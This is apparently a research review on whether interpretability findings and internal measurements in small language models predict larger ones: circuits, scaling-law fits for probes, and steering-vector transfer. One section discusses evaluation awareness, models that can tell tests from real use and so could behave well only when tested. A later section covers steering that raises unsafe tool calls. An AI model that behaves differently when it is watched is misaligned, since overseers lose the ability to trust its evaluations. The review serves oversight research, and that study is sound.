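Lieberum and colleagues mention that one might have expected a mechanism like induction heads, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its answer, finds the correct text and reads off the letter. They instead found "content gatherer" heads, which carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, and "correct letter" heads, which use that information to attend to the right letter and raise its score. They discuss the expectation only alongside the result that refuted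 it, so it doesn't count as a prediction, but it is a fair example of what an expert on small models might have guessed.

The methods carried over to Chinchilla much better than the guess did. The team could still calculate each component's direct contribution to the answer, inspect attention patterns and patch activations from one question into another. They found that 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the team patched in the activations of all 45 components from another question, the model mostly gave that question's answer. However, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when indirect effects were included, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this.

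They were less able to explain what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent something like "the Nth item in a list". This explanation held when they changed the punctuation between the options. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads seem to represent partly position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D.

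Researchers can therefore check many predictions about which components of a 70B model matter and what they attend to. Predictions about what the components represent are harder to check, because even a team with full access to the model could only partly determine this.

### Circuits at 70 billion parameters and above

Later studies of open models have found more complete circuits at this scale. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, a model from Meta, patterns such as "cat dog cat", "sun map sun", "key box". To continue with "key", the model has to pick up the rule that the third word repeats the first. They found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

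1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" label the third word of each example by its role, here "same as the first", largely regardless of which word it is.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict which role comes next.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

Disabling the most important heads in any of these groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer down to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers did so only when nearly all of them were disabled.

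Olsson and colleagues had suggested that ordinary induction heads might also handle abstract patterns. Anyone who relied on that suggestion would have looked for the wrong heads, because a head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated only 0.13 with its score as an ordinary one. It correlated 0.82 with the head's function-vector score, so a much better guide would have been Yin and Steinhardt's result that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in models above a billion parameters.

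Yang and colleagues studied only one model, so their paper doesn't compare models of different sizes. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) followed up by training transformers from scratch on the same kind of task, and these also developed symbol abstraction heads. This is encouraging for mechanistic continuity, but researchers found the mechanism in a large model first and then looked for it in models trained for the purpose, which is the reverse of predicting a large model's internals from a small one. A small general-purpose language model might still do the task differently, or not at all.

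The largest comparison concerns how models track what characters in a story believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, followed by a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. The paper proposes that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. To answer the question, the model matches the markers for Carla and the cup to find the right drink's marker ("second"), then looks up the word that marker stands for.

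They tested this in Llama-3-70B by taking the activations at the end of another prompt, where the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink, and inserting them into the story about beer and coffee. The model should answer "tea" if the activations already contain the word, and "beer" if they contain only the marker "first". An answer of "beer" would be hard to explain otherwise, because it is not the right answer to either prompt. Activations from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and those from beyond layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56, as the proposal requires.

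Prakash and colleagues repeated their patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B and concluded that both use the same mechanism. A researcher who had studied only the 14B model and predicted the same mechanism in the 405B model would have been right, even though the larger model is from another family and almost 29 times the size. The team made this agreement more likely by choosing models that already did well on the task. They also lacked the computing power to repeat their finer tests, which isolate the directions that carry the markers, on either model.

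Predicting those directions would probably be much harder. When the team tested Llama-3-70B on stories from another collection, it appeared to follow the same steps, but its activations carried the markers in significantly different directions. A researcher could predict the algorithm correctly and still not know which directions to monitor, even in a model she had already studied using other stories.

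## Predicting internal measurements from fitted curves

Researchers may be able to predict the value of an internal quantity in a larger model even if they can't predict which heads or directions the model will use. They measure the quantity in models of several sizes, fit a curve, extend it to the larger size, and then measure the larger model to see how far off the prediction was. Developers already predict a model's training loss (its average error at predicting text) this way.

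The usual curve is a power law,

m(N) = A × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters, m is the measured quantity, and the fit supplies the constants A and b. Each doubling of N multiplies m by the same factor, 2^b. If b is −0.22, for example, each doubling lowers m by about 14%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend.

Extending the power law beyond the models in the fit assumes that each doubling of model size still multiplies m by the same factor, and that nothing else that affects m, such as the training data, changes along with size. It also assumes that m measures the same thing in a small model as in a large one, which is harder to check. A rising power law has no upper limit, but many internal measurements do. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a rising power law fitted to AUROCs must fail at some size.

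### A forecast of evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Such a model could behave well only during tests, so developers would like to predict how strong this ability will be in their next model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and claimed that this allows forecasts for larger models.

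They measured it with probes. For each layer of each model, they averaged the activations on 203 pairs of made-up prompts, separately for the "testing" and "deployment" versions, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. They then scored 400 prompts from another collection, the Situational Awareness Dataset, by how far each prompt's activations pointed along that direction. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. For each model they kept the best layer and recorded how far its AUROC was from 0.5.

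An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts the same as one of 0.7. This is defensible because a probe that reliably ranks the prompts backwards still separates them. But a direction can then count as evidence of awareness even if it points towards "testing" on the made-up prompts and towards "deployment" on the others. Formatting also affects the AUROC. When the team tried three chat templates (the markup around a user's message) on one model, the default gave a substantially higher AUROC than the other two.

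The abstract mentions 15 models from four families, but the paper names only ten: five sizes of Gemma-3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The other five may be from Qwen2.5, a fifth family that the team tested and then left out, but the paper says only that there were "several" of these. Only Gemma-3 had enough sizes to show whether the trend was curved, since two sizes can't distinguish a curve from a straight line or from chance. The largest Gemma-3 model was an outlier in how the AUROC varied across layers. Above 27 billion parameters, the curve is fitted to a single model, Llama-3.1-70B. The paper doesn't state the exponent of its power law. It also doesn't test the curve on a model left out of the fit, so its claim about forecasting is untested.

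The omission of Qwen2.5 matters more than the count. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded these models partly because they had anomalous patterns, which the team connects with reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. An appendix shows that awareness in these models did not increase with size, as the team had hypothesized it would. The team may have been right to suspect contamination, but removing a family partly because it doesn't fit makes a trend look more general than it is, so exclusion rules need to be fixed beforehand.

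### The same measurement with more sizes

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, re-examined the question in 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek used the same made-up prompt pairs and 400 test prompts, but most of the models were different, with Gemma 2 in place of Gemma-3 and Llama 3.2 in place of Llama 3.1. Manek also reports the highest AUROC of any layer rather than the greatest distance from 0.5. The study is therefore not an exact replication and can't show that the earlier measurements were wrong.

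The trend isn't universal. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.791 at 1.5B and 0.792 at 3B, fell to 0.690 at 7B, and was 0.754 at 14B and 0.730 at 32B. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B. The highest score in the study, 0.873, came from a 1B Llama model.

Manek also tested the contamination explanation. If Qwen models had memorized the test prompts, they should complete them from the first 60% and assign them higher probability than similar text. They did neither, and their completions were no closer to the originals than those of the other families. Manek acknowledges that these checks can't rule out that the models learned about AI testing more generally from their training data. But the checks leave little reason to exclude Qwen2.5 and keep the others.

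Neither study reports what someone with only the small models would have predicted, but Manek's numbers are enough to calculate it. The table below gives four predictions from the three smallest Qwen models. The first extends a straight line fitted to AUROC against the logarithm of model size. The next two extend power laws, one fitted to AUROC minus 0.5 and the other to 1 minus AUROC. The last is a baseline that assumes AUROC stays the same as in the largest of the three models.

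| Target | Straight line | Power law, distance from 0.5 | Power law, distance from 1 | Same as 3B | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.730 |

Every prediction is too high, and the baseline is the most accurate of the four at all three sizes. The curves all fit the same three points but diverge more the further they are extrapolated. The power law for the distance from 0.5 is closest to what Chaudhary and colleagues had in mind. It predicts a perfect probe at somewhat under 40 billion parameters and, beyond that, AUROCs above 1, which are impossible.

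The result also depends heavily on which models count as small. If the researcher had also measured the 7B model, her straight line would have been almost flat, and she would have predicted 0.74 at 14B and 0.73 at 32B. Both predictions are close, but a flat line implies that size doesn't matter, and the plain average of the four source models would have done about as well.

In Gemma 2 the same method seems to succeed. A straight line through the 2B and 9B models predicts 0.59 at 27B, and Manek observed 0.586. This match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a line fits any two points perfectly, so she could not have told from the fit whether a line was the wrong shape. With 200 test prompts of each kind, sampling error makes an AUROC in this range uncertain by roughly 0.025, and extending the line to 27B about doubles that, so a miss of only 0.004 was partly luck. If she had made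 the same kind of prediction in Qwen2.5, from the 0.5B and 1.5B models to the 7B, she would have been wrong by more than 0.2.

### Where the probe works best

Manek's more striking result is that the layer where the probe works best changes with model size. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was a third of the way up at 0.5B, almost at the top at 1.5B and 3B, and a little above the middle at 7B. At 14B and 32B, it was in the first few layers. In Gemma 2, it was near the top in the two smaller models and less than a third of the way up in the largest. Someone who had seen only the small models would have looked for the signal too near the top of the large ones.

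Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early on. This seems unlikely for the 14B model. Its relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first of its 48 layers, and Manek took the activations from just before each layer's attention. At that point no information has moved between positions, so the activations at each position depend only on the token there. A probe that averages over them can detect very little beyond which words a prompt contains.

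If so, the probe's best score reflects vocabulary in the 14B model but reflects something the model has computed in the 3B model. The two numbers then measure different things, and there is no reason to expect one curve to pass through both. The position of a maximum is also hard to predict reliably. If the early and late layers score almost equally well, a small change in either score can move the peak from one end of the model to the other.

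Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, so a high score needn't show up in behaviour. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models had the highest AUROCs in their family, but when Manek asked them directly whether a prompt came from a test, they did no better than guessing.

### Probes that follow a curve

Probe scores can be predictable. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found regular curves for six other properties, partly in the same Qwen2.5 models. They trained probes to detect false statements, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), policy violations, harmful requests, and harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks or in documents that an AI agent reads. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the part that determined the label. One pair consisted of the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he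 served in the Marine Corps.

They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. On true and false statements, with a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B Qwen model to 0.056 in the 72B one. The fitted curve was

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

with N in billions of parameters. This form is better suited to extrapolation than a rising power law, because the error can go on falling towards zero without becoming impossible. Other model families and tasks followed curves of the same form, but with different constants, so a researcher who wants to predict a new family has to start by measuring its small models.

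Wu and Wei then ran the held-out-scale test that the evaluation-awareness paper lacked. They fitted the laws to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error at the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were that close when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

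A margin of 0.02 is rather generous, though. On their own curve for true and false statements, the error falls by only about 0.014 from 7B to 14B, so predicting that the 14B model would have the same error as the 7B model would probably have counted as a success too. The comparison with a straight line shows that the power law is the better curve, but not how much a researcher gains over fitting no curve at all.

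They also write that they recorded each prediction before measuring the larger model, which would bring the work close to prospective prediction. But the main text doesn't cite a public, dated record of those predictions. They chose the shape of their curve for the number of labels by comparing six functions on all seven Qwen2.5 models, including the largest. So for that family, at least, the form of the law wasn't independent of the results it was used to predict.

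Wu and Wei's probes followed a curve and Manek's, in the same model family, did not, most likely because Wu and Wei tested their probes on the same kind of examples they had trained them on. Manek's probes had to transfer from made-up prompts to a different collection. Their AUROC therefore depends both on how clearly the model represents the distinction and on how well one particular direction works on the new examples, and the second could vary erratically from model to model. A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation. Wu and Wei found that small models need many more labels than large ones, about 8,200 against 240, to get halfway from chance to the best achievable error. Too few examples should therefore have held back Manek's smallest models most and let the larger ones pull ahead.

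Another way to make a measurement mean the same thing at every size is to build it into the model. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B, whose predictions pass through a module of labelled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that curves fitted to much smaller models predicted three of four interpretability metrics for the 8B model within tight bounds. The metrics include how accurately the model identifies concepts and how much of its prediction passes through them. This is the developer's report on its own product. It is also limited evidence for mechanistic continuity in ordinary models, because training pushed every Steerling model towards the same internal structure.

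### Predicting a model before it exists

In all the Qwen and Gemma comparisons, the larger model already existed. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a prediction about a model before they trained it.

Wortsman and colleagues studied the attention logit, the raw score for how well a query matches a key. An attention head converts these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If the scores become very large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token, and training can fail, with the loss rising instead of falling. Developers had seen this in very large models, and Wortsman and colleagues showed that it also happens in small ones if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, is high enough.

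They then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained models of several sizes at several learning rates and recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 updates.
2. They noticed that every run in which this value exceeded 10,000 went on to fail.
3. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the values across model sizes.
4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve put the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, above 10,000. They predicted that its training would fail.
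5. They trained the model. It failed, and its largest logit was close to the value on the curve.

This is the clearest success among the curve-fitting studies. The prediction specified both a quantity and a consequence, and either could have been wrong. It also seems to have beaten the obvious baseline of assuming no change from the largest source model, which would have predicted that training succeeds.

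Unlike most researchers who run probe studies, the team also had evidence that the quantity they measured affects performance. They forced the attention logits in a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. Learning got worse at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or MLP layers. This experiment gave them evidence for the threshold beyond the pattern in their existing runs.

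They found a second problem in a similar way. The gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter, shrank as models grew and were approaching 10^−8, a constant that a standard training algorithm adds to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are that small, adding the constant makes the updates too weak. Lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the 4.8B model at a high learning rate.

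The logit prediction is still only one success with one target model, and it was not publicly registered. It also concerns a very simple property. The size of the largest attention logit shows whether training is about to break down, but not what any head is for, and two models could have identical values while using quite different circuits.

### Predicting when induction heads form

A curve can also predict when a mechanism appears. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (how many sequences of text the model processes per update) and context sizes (how many tokens each sequence contains). They dated the formation of induction heads to the point where the highest induction score in the model starts to rise. With B for batch size and C for context size, the number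 of updates until then was

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Doubling the batch size thus makes induction heads appear after about 23% fewer updates, and doubling the context size after about 35% fewer. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives roughly 400 updates. Yin and Steinhardt found that these heads appear in Pythia closer to 1,000 updates, but they weren't dating the start of the rise.

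The formula omits the number of parameters because it made no detectable difference. When Aoyama and colleagues included it, its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063. The best prediction for a larger model with the same training settings is therefore the same time as in the small one. This result supports mechanistic continuity, but the baseline of "the same as before" also predicts it. The formula is more useful for the other two variables, where it predicts changes that the baseline would miss.

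In models trained on ordinary text, induction heads emerged sooner when the context was longer, whereas the theory of Muşat and colleagues predicts that doubling the context length roughly quadruples the time until one emerges. Aoyama and colleagues, discussing a similar conflict with another study, suggest that longer contexts make the right earlier token harder to find but also give the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of words to learn from. An artificial task can isolate the first effect, but in ordinary text the other two seem to outweigh it. The theory may therefore be correct for its own setting and still predict the wrong direction of change for a real language model.

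The formula fits very well, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times, measured in tokens. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of the models, it predicted the rest fairly well. But they split the models at random, so the fit could include large ones, and this isn't a held-out-scale test. The team trained 29 of the 35 models itself, none with more than 350 million parameters. The other six were Pythia models, which all have the same batch and context size. So nobody has yet checked whether the two exponents hold for models above 350 million parameters. The formula also doesn't predict whether induction heads will form at all. They never formed in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which the team left out of the fit.

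### Badly tuned small models

A small model can also give poor predictions because it was trained badly. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much this choice affects predictions of loss. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with 268 million.

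The result depended mostly on how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. When they took the best of 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they found one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a researcher tries only a few combinations, her small models will probably fall short of their best performance by varying amounts, and her curve will partly reflect those shortfalls. Trying many combinations is more practical with small models, since one training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 1,000 runs at 34 million.

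Even with good tuning, the curves were reliable only near the data. When Lourie and colleagues refit the curves to different samples of runs, they agreed over the measured sizes but diverged beyond them. This is a general problem with extrapolation, so it should affect the evaluation-awareness curves at least as strongly, since those are fitted to a handful of sizes with one model at each.

The study concerns loss, and no one has run the equivalent for an internal measurement. Tuning probably matters there too, because the attention logits that Wortsman and colleagues measured depended on the learning rate as well as on size, and batch size affects when induction heads form. An apparent effect of size on a model's internals could therefore come from how well its developers tuned it. Researchers who work with released models such as Qwen2.5 usually can't check this, because they have only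 one finished model of each size.

This remedy is harder to apply to internal measurements. Loss has a best value, so Lourie and colleagues could try 256 combinations and keep the one with the lowest loss. The depth of a representation and the strength of evaluation awareness have no best value, and if a researcher picked the run with the highest AUROC at each size, her choice of runs would shape the trend she was trying to measure. She would have to select runs by loss, then measure the internal quantity in several of the best ones at each size. If the measurements vary as much between runs of the same size as between small and large models, she has no trend to extend. For evaluation awareness, even this may be impossible, because models small enough to train hundreds of times may not represent the difference between a test and ordinary use at all.

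## Predicting what an intervention will do

Predictions about interventions mostly avoid the main weakness of probes, which can pick up information that a model doesn't use. Suppose the fictional researcher finds a direction in a small model that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. She then predicts that steering a larger model along the corresponding direction will make it refuse less often. She will be right only if the larger model's later layers respond to that direction.

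A successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. A strong push can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and pushes in many unrelated directions might disturb the same behaviour. So the researcher also has to show that pushes of the same size in other directions don't have the same effect.

### Repairing the mistakes of GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, came close to predicting an intervention's effect from a smaller model. They started from the name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 Small, where S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. They found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, and then tested it on a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace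 and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. Medium's answer was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time.

The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 attention heads. Mostly the same heads copied the answer in both tasks, but on the colour task the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the copying heads no useful signal. Based on the circuit from GPT-2 Small, the copying heads should attend less to the wrong colours if the inhibition heads attended only to those colours. The team forced three inhibition heads to do this, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

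These accuracies overstate how impressive the prediction was, because the team had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads to them. Once directed there, the negative mover head lowers the scores of the wrong answers directly, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The inhibition heads are a better test because they work through the copying heads, which might not have responded. But the copying heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

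Merullo and colleagues write that the analysis of GPT-2 Small allowed "accurate predictions" about GPT-2 Medium. But they had already traced both circuits in Medium. They got the idea for the repair from Small and used the traces from Medium to decide which heads to change. The models also differ in an important way on the name-tracking task. Medium's negative mover head lowers the score of the repeated name and contributes more to the right answer than any other head, whereas the equivalent heads in Small lower the score of the right name.

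### Transferring a steering vector

Later studies transfer the intervention itself. A researcher can't simply copy a steering vector from one model to another, because the models usually have activations of different lengths, and even at equal lengths the same position in the list of numbers would mean different things. She first has to fit an affine map, which consists of a matrix A and a constant vector p. The procedure is as follows:

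1. In the source model, average the activations at one layer over prompts that show a behaviour, and again over prompts that don't. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v.
2. Run the same text through both models and record their activations, h_S in the source and h_T in the target. Choose A and p so that A h_S + p is as close as possible to h_T on average.
3. Convert the steering vector to Av + p.
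4. Scale the result to a chosen strength and add it to the target's activations while the target generates text.
5. Measure the target's behaviour, and compare it with the effect of a steering vector built in the target itself.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that such a map exists between models that share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. They explained this by proposing that all such models draw on one universal set of features, and that each model keeps a different projection of it. They tested the hypothesis on one pair, the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2. In one example, the unsteered 9B model continued a passage by writing about a new religion. When they added a vector for dogs from the 2B model, it wrote about a dog-catcher.

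In their main test, they built a vector in the 2B model from 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful ones, and it changed the 9B model's refusals about as much as the 9B model's own vector did. But they averaged only 15 responses at each strength. A refusal rate based on 15 responses has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the two vectors' effects could differ considerably without the test showing it.

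They also used 13 multiple-choice tasks, on topics such as narcissism and whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer to the other, first with its own vector and then with the transferred one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.728 to 0.981 across tasks.

I don't think these correlations show much. They compare the model's preferences after steering, but the relevant quantity is how much each vector changed those preferences. The model leans towards different answers on different questions before any steering, and weak steering leaves most of those differences in place. At a strength of zero, the two versions would be the same unsteered model and the correlation would be 1. A transferred vector that did almost nothing could therefore score well. Steering with a random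 vector of the same size would have shown how high the correlation gets without a meaningful vector, but the paper doesn't include this control for steering.

Adding p in step 3 is also questionable. If you convert the two averages from step 1 separately and then subtract, p cancels and leaves only Av. Keeping p adds the same offset to every transferred vector, whatever behaviour the vector is for. The two later studies of transfer to larger models, described below, leave p out.

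Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results with affine maps at about the same time. Bello and colleagues also ask at what point transfer fails, and whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a gap about a fifth as wide, within the Qwen3 family. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often stop to check it in paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait". Vitenko built a direction in a 1.7B model that makes the model continue the solution instead of stopping to check.

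The direction came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Vitenko took 35 points from a single solution, each just before the model expressed doubt about its own work. At each point, Vitenko edited the description to predict the next step of the solution, then measured how the rebuilt activation changed. The direction is the average of these changes. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortened the 1.7B model's output by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

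Vitenko then mapped the direction into three larger models. In the table, a strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the activation it is added to. The tokens saved and the first accuracy column cover 400 questions from MATH, a harder set, and the last column covers 128 competition problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, competitions |
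|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction shortened the output of every model, the largest of which was 138 times the size of the source model. Vitenko tuned the strengths to make the reductions similar, so their similarity doesn't show that the size of the effect was successfully predicted. For each target, Vitenko tried several strengths on development questions, set aside those that lowered accuracy too much, and kept the one whose reduction was closest to the source model's.

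Tuning is much less likely to explain why the output got shorter at all. When Vitenko sent random directions from the 1.7B model through the same maps, they made the output 3.5 to 7.2% longer. The transferred direction also shortened the output more than directions Vitenko built in the 8B and 30B models by contrasting their own activations, which shortened it by 26.7% and 25.9%.

The competition problems are a better test of prediction, because Vitenko didn't tune the strengths on them. Someone who had seen only the 1.7B model would have predicted that the direction lowers accuracy on hard problems, and it did in every target. But they could have predicted this without knowing anything about the direction, because every other method Vitenko tried for shortening the reasoning also lowered accuracy on these problems. And if they had expected the same 7-point loss as in the 1.7B model, they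 would have overestimated the loss in all three larger models.

Vitenko also tried to read the larger models with the small model's autoencoder, and this worked only partly. The rebuilt activations captured 0.334 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 30B model, compared with 0.632 in the 1.7B model itself. The maps alone, without putting activations into words, captured 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss came from the descriptions.

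Vitenko also measured how likely the small and large models were to start doubting after reading the same text. Where the models differed, the descriptions of their activations should have differed in the same way, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19. The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had read, so the small model's autoencoder revealed very little about how the large model differed from the small one. Someone studying a new model for safety problems would especially want to know how it differs from the old one.

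### Does steering weaken with size?

If a push of a given relative size had less effect in larger models, the tuned strengths should rise with model size. In Vitenko's results they fell from 1.00 to 0.75 and then rose to 1.50. Someone who had seen the first three models would probably have guessed about 0.75 for the 235B model, half the strength Vitenko chose. There was little room to guess too high, because at a strength of 2 the 235B model hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts.

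Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied three more pairs of models in *PRISM*. These models can call software tools, for example to filter job applicants, and sometimes propose calls that would carry out a harmful request. In the smaller model of each pair, they built a direction associated with such calls and mapped it into the larger one. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the rate of unsafe calls. The comparison is only rough because the figures for the smaller models are for directions built and tested in a single language, while the others are for directions built from five languages.

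| Models | In the smaller model | Transferred to the larger model | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +59 | +76 | +1 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +6 | +4 | +7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +24 | +28 | +77 |

Steering shows no sign here of weakening with model size. A prediction that the larger model would show the same effect as the smaller one would have been within a few points for Ministral and Llama and 17 points too low for Qwen. But when the team reversed the direction to prevent unsafe calls, the effect in Llama was somewhat weaker in the larger model, at 35 points compared with about 44 in the smaller one.

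The larger models' own directions don't follow this pattern. The larger Qwen model rarely makes unsafe calls, so there were probably too few examples to build a good direction. The team applied the larger Llama model's own direction at twice the strength of the transferred one, which may explain part of that gap. The measurements also depend on which AI model judges the calls. With different judges, the reduction in the 70B Llama model ranged from 12 to 39 points.

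Three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Bonás and colleagues also chose the steering strengths on the larger models, under a limit on how much they could harm ordinary tool use. The effects may be similar partly because they applied the same selection rule at both sizes.

### How much of the target the researcher has seen

In all these studies, the researchers examined the target in some way before they measured the final effect. What we can conclude from a successful intervention depends on how much they had seen.

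If a researcher tunes the layer or the strength on the target's behaviour, success shows that the source model's direction works in the target at some setting, but not that she could have predicted that setting or the size of the effect. All three studies of transfer to larger models have this limitation. Bello and colleagues tried various layers and strengths in both of their models before they fitted the map. Vitenko fixed the layer in advance, about 70% of the way up each model, but tuned the strength. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer with a probe trained on the target's responses, then tuned the strength.

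After such tuning, the researcher has to test on fresh prompts, as Vitenko and Bonás and colleagues did. She also needs to tune the random directions as thoroughly as the real one, because if she tries 20 layers and 10 strengths, one of the 200 settings may look good by chance. She can then judge whether the transferred effect is large or small by comparing it with the effect of the target's own vector, tuned in the same way.

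Success would mean more if the only data she took from the target were unlabelled activations, used to fit the map, and she chose the intervention's layer and strength without looking at the target's behaviour. It would then show that the direction affects both models in the same way once she has converted between their coordinates. But it would be evidence of shared features, not necessarily shared circuits. Both models could have a representation of "about to write 'Wait'" that affects their output but is computed differently in each, and the map would still match the two representations.

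The text used to fit the map also matters. Vitenko's text included reasoning written by the larger models, so the map was fitted partly on their activations in solutions that could contain expressions of self-doubt. Bonás and colleagues fitted their map only on harmless requests. Their test is stricter because the map had to transfer a direction for behaviour that was absent from the text used to fit it.

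A random direction is a rather weak control for this design. In the larger models that Bonás and colleagues studied, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by less than 2 points. But they also built a direction after shuffling the labels marking which prompts had led to unsafe calls. In the 70B Llama model, this direction raised the rate by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the real one. A random direction mostly misses the few directions along which a model's activations vary strongly, while one built from activations tends to follow them even if its labels are meaningless. The transferred direction's effect in that model may therefore have had little to do with what it was supposed to represent.

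The map needs a control too, and Murphy and Brostow (2026) used a shuffled map in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on some of the words and tested it on the rest. For the control, they fitted the rotation after pairing each word with the wrong word in the other model, so that "dog" might go with "teapot". If a shuffled map steered the target just as well, the result would not depend on the correspondence between the models.

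Murphy and Brostow's real maps worked on words they had not used in the fit. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text and rotated it into a Qwen model that can see images. When they added the rotated direction to the Qwen model's activations for a photo of a dog, the model answered "elephant". They compared language models of similar size from different families, so they didn't test prediction from small models to large ones. But their result suggests that transfer isn't limited to models from one developer. The three studies of transfer to larger models can't show this because each stayed within families.

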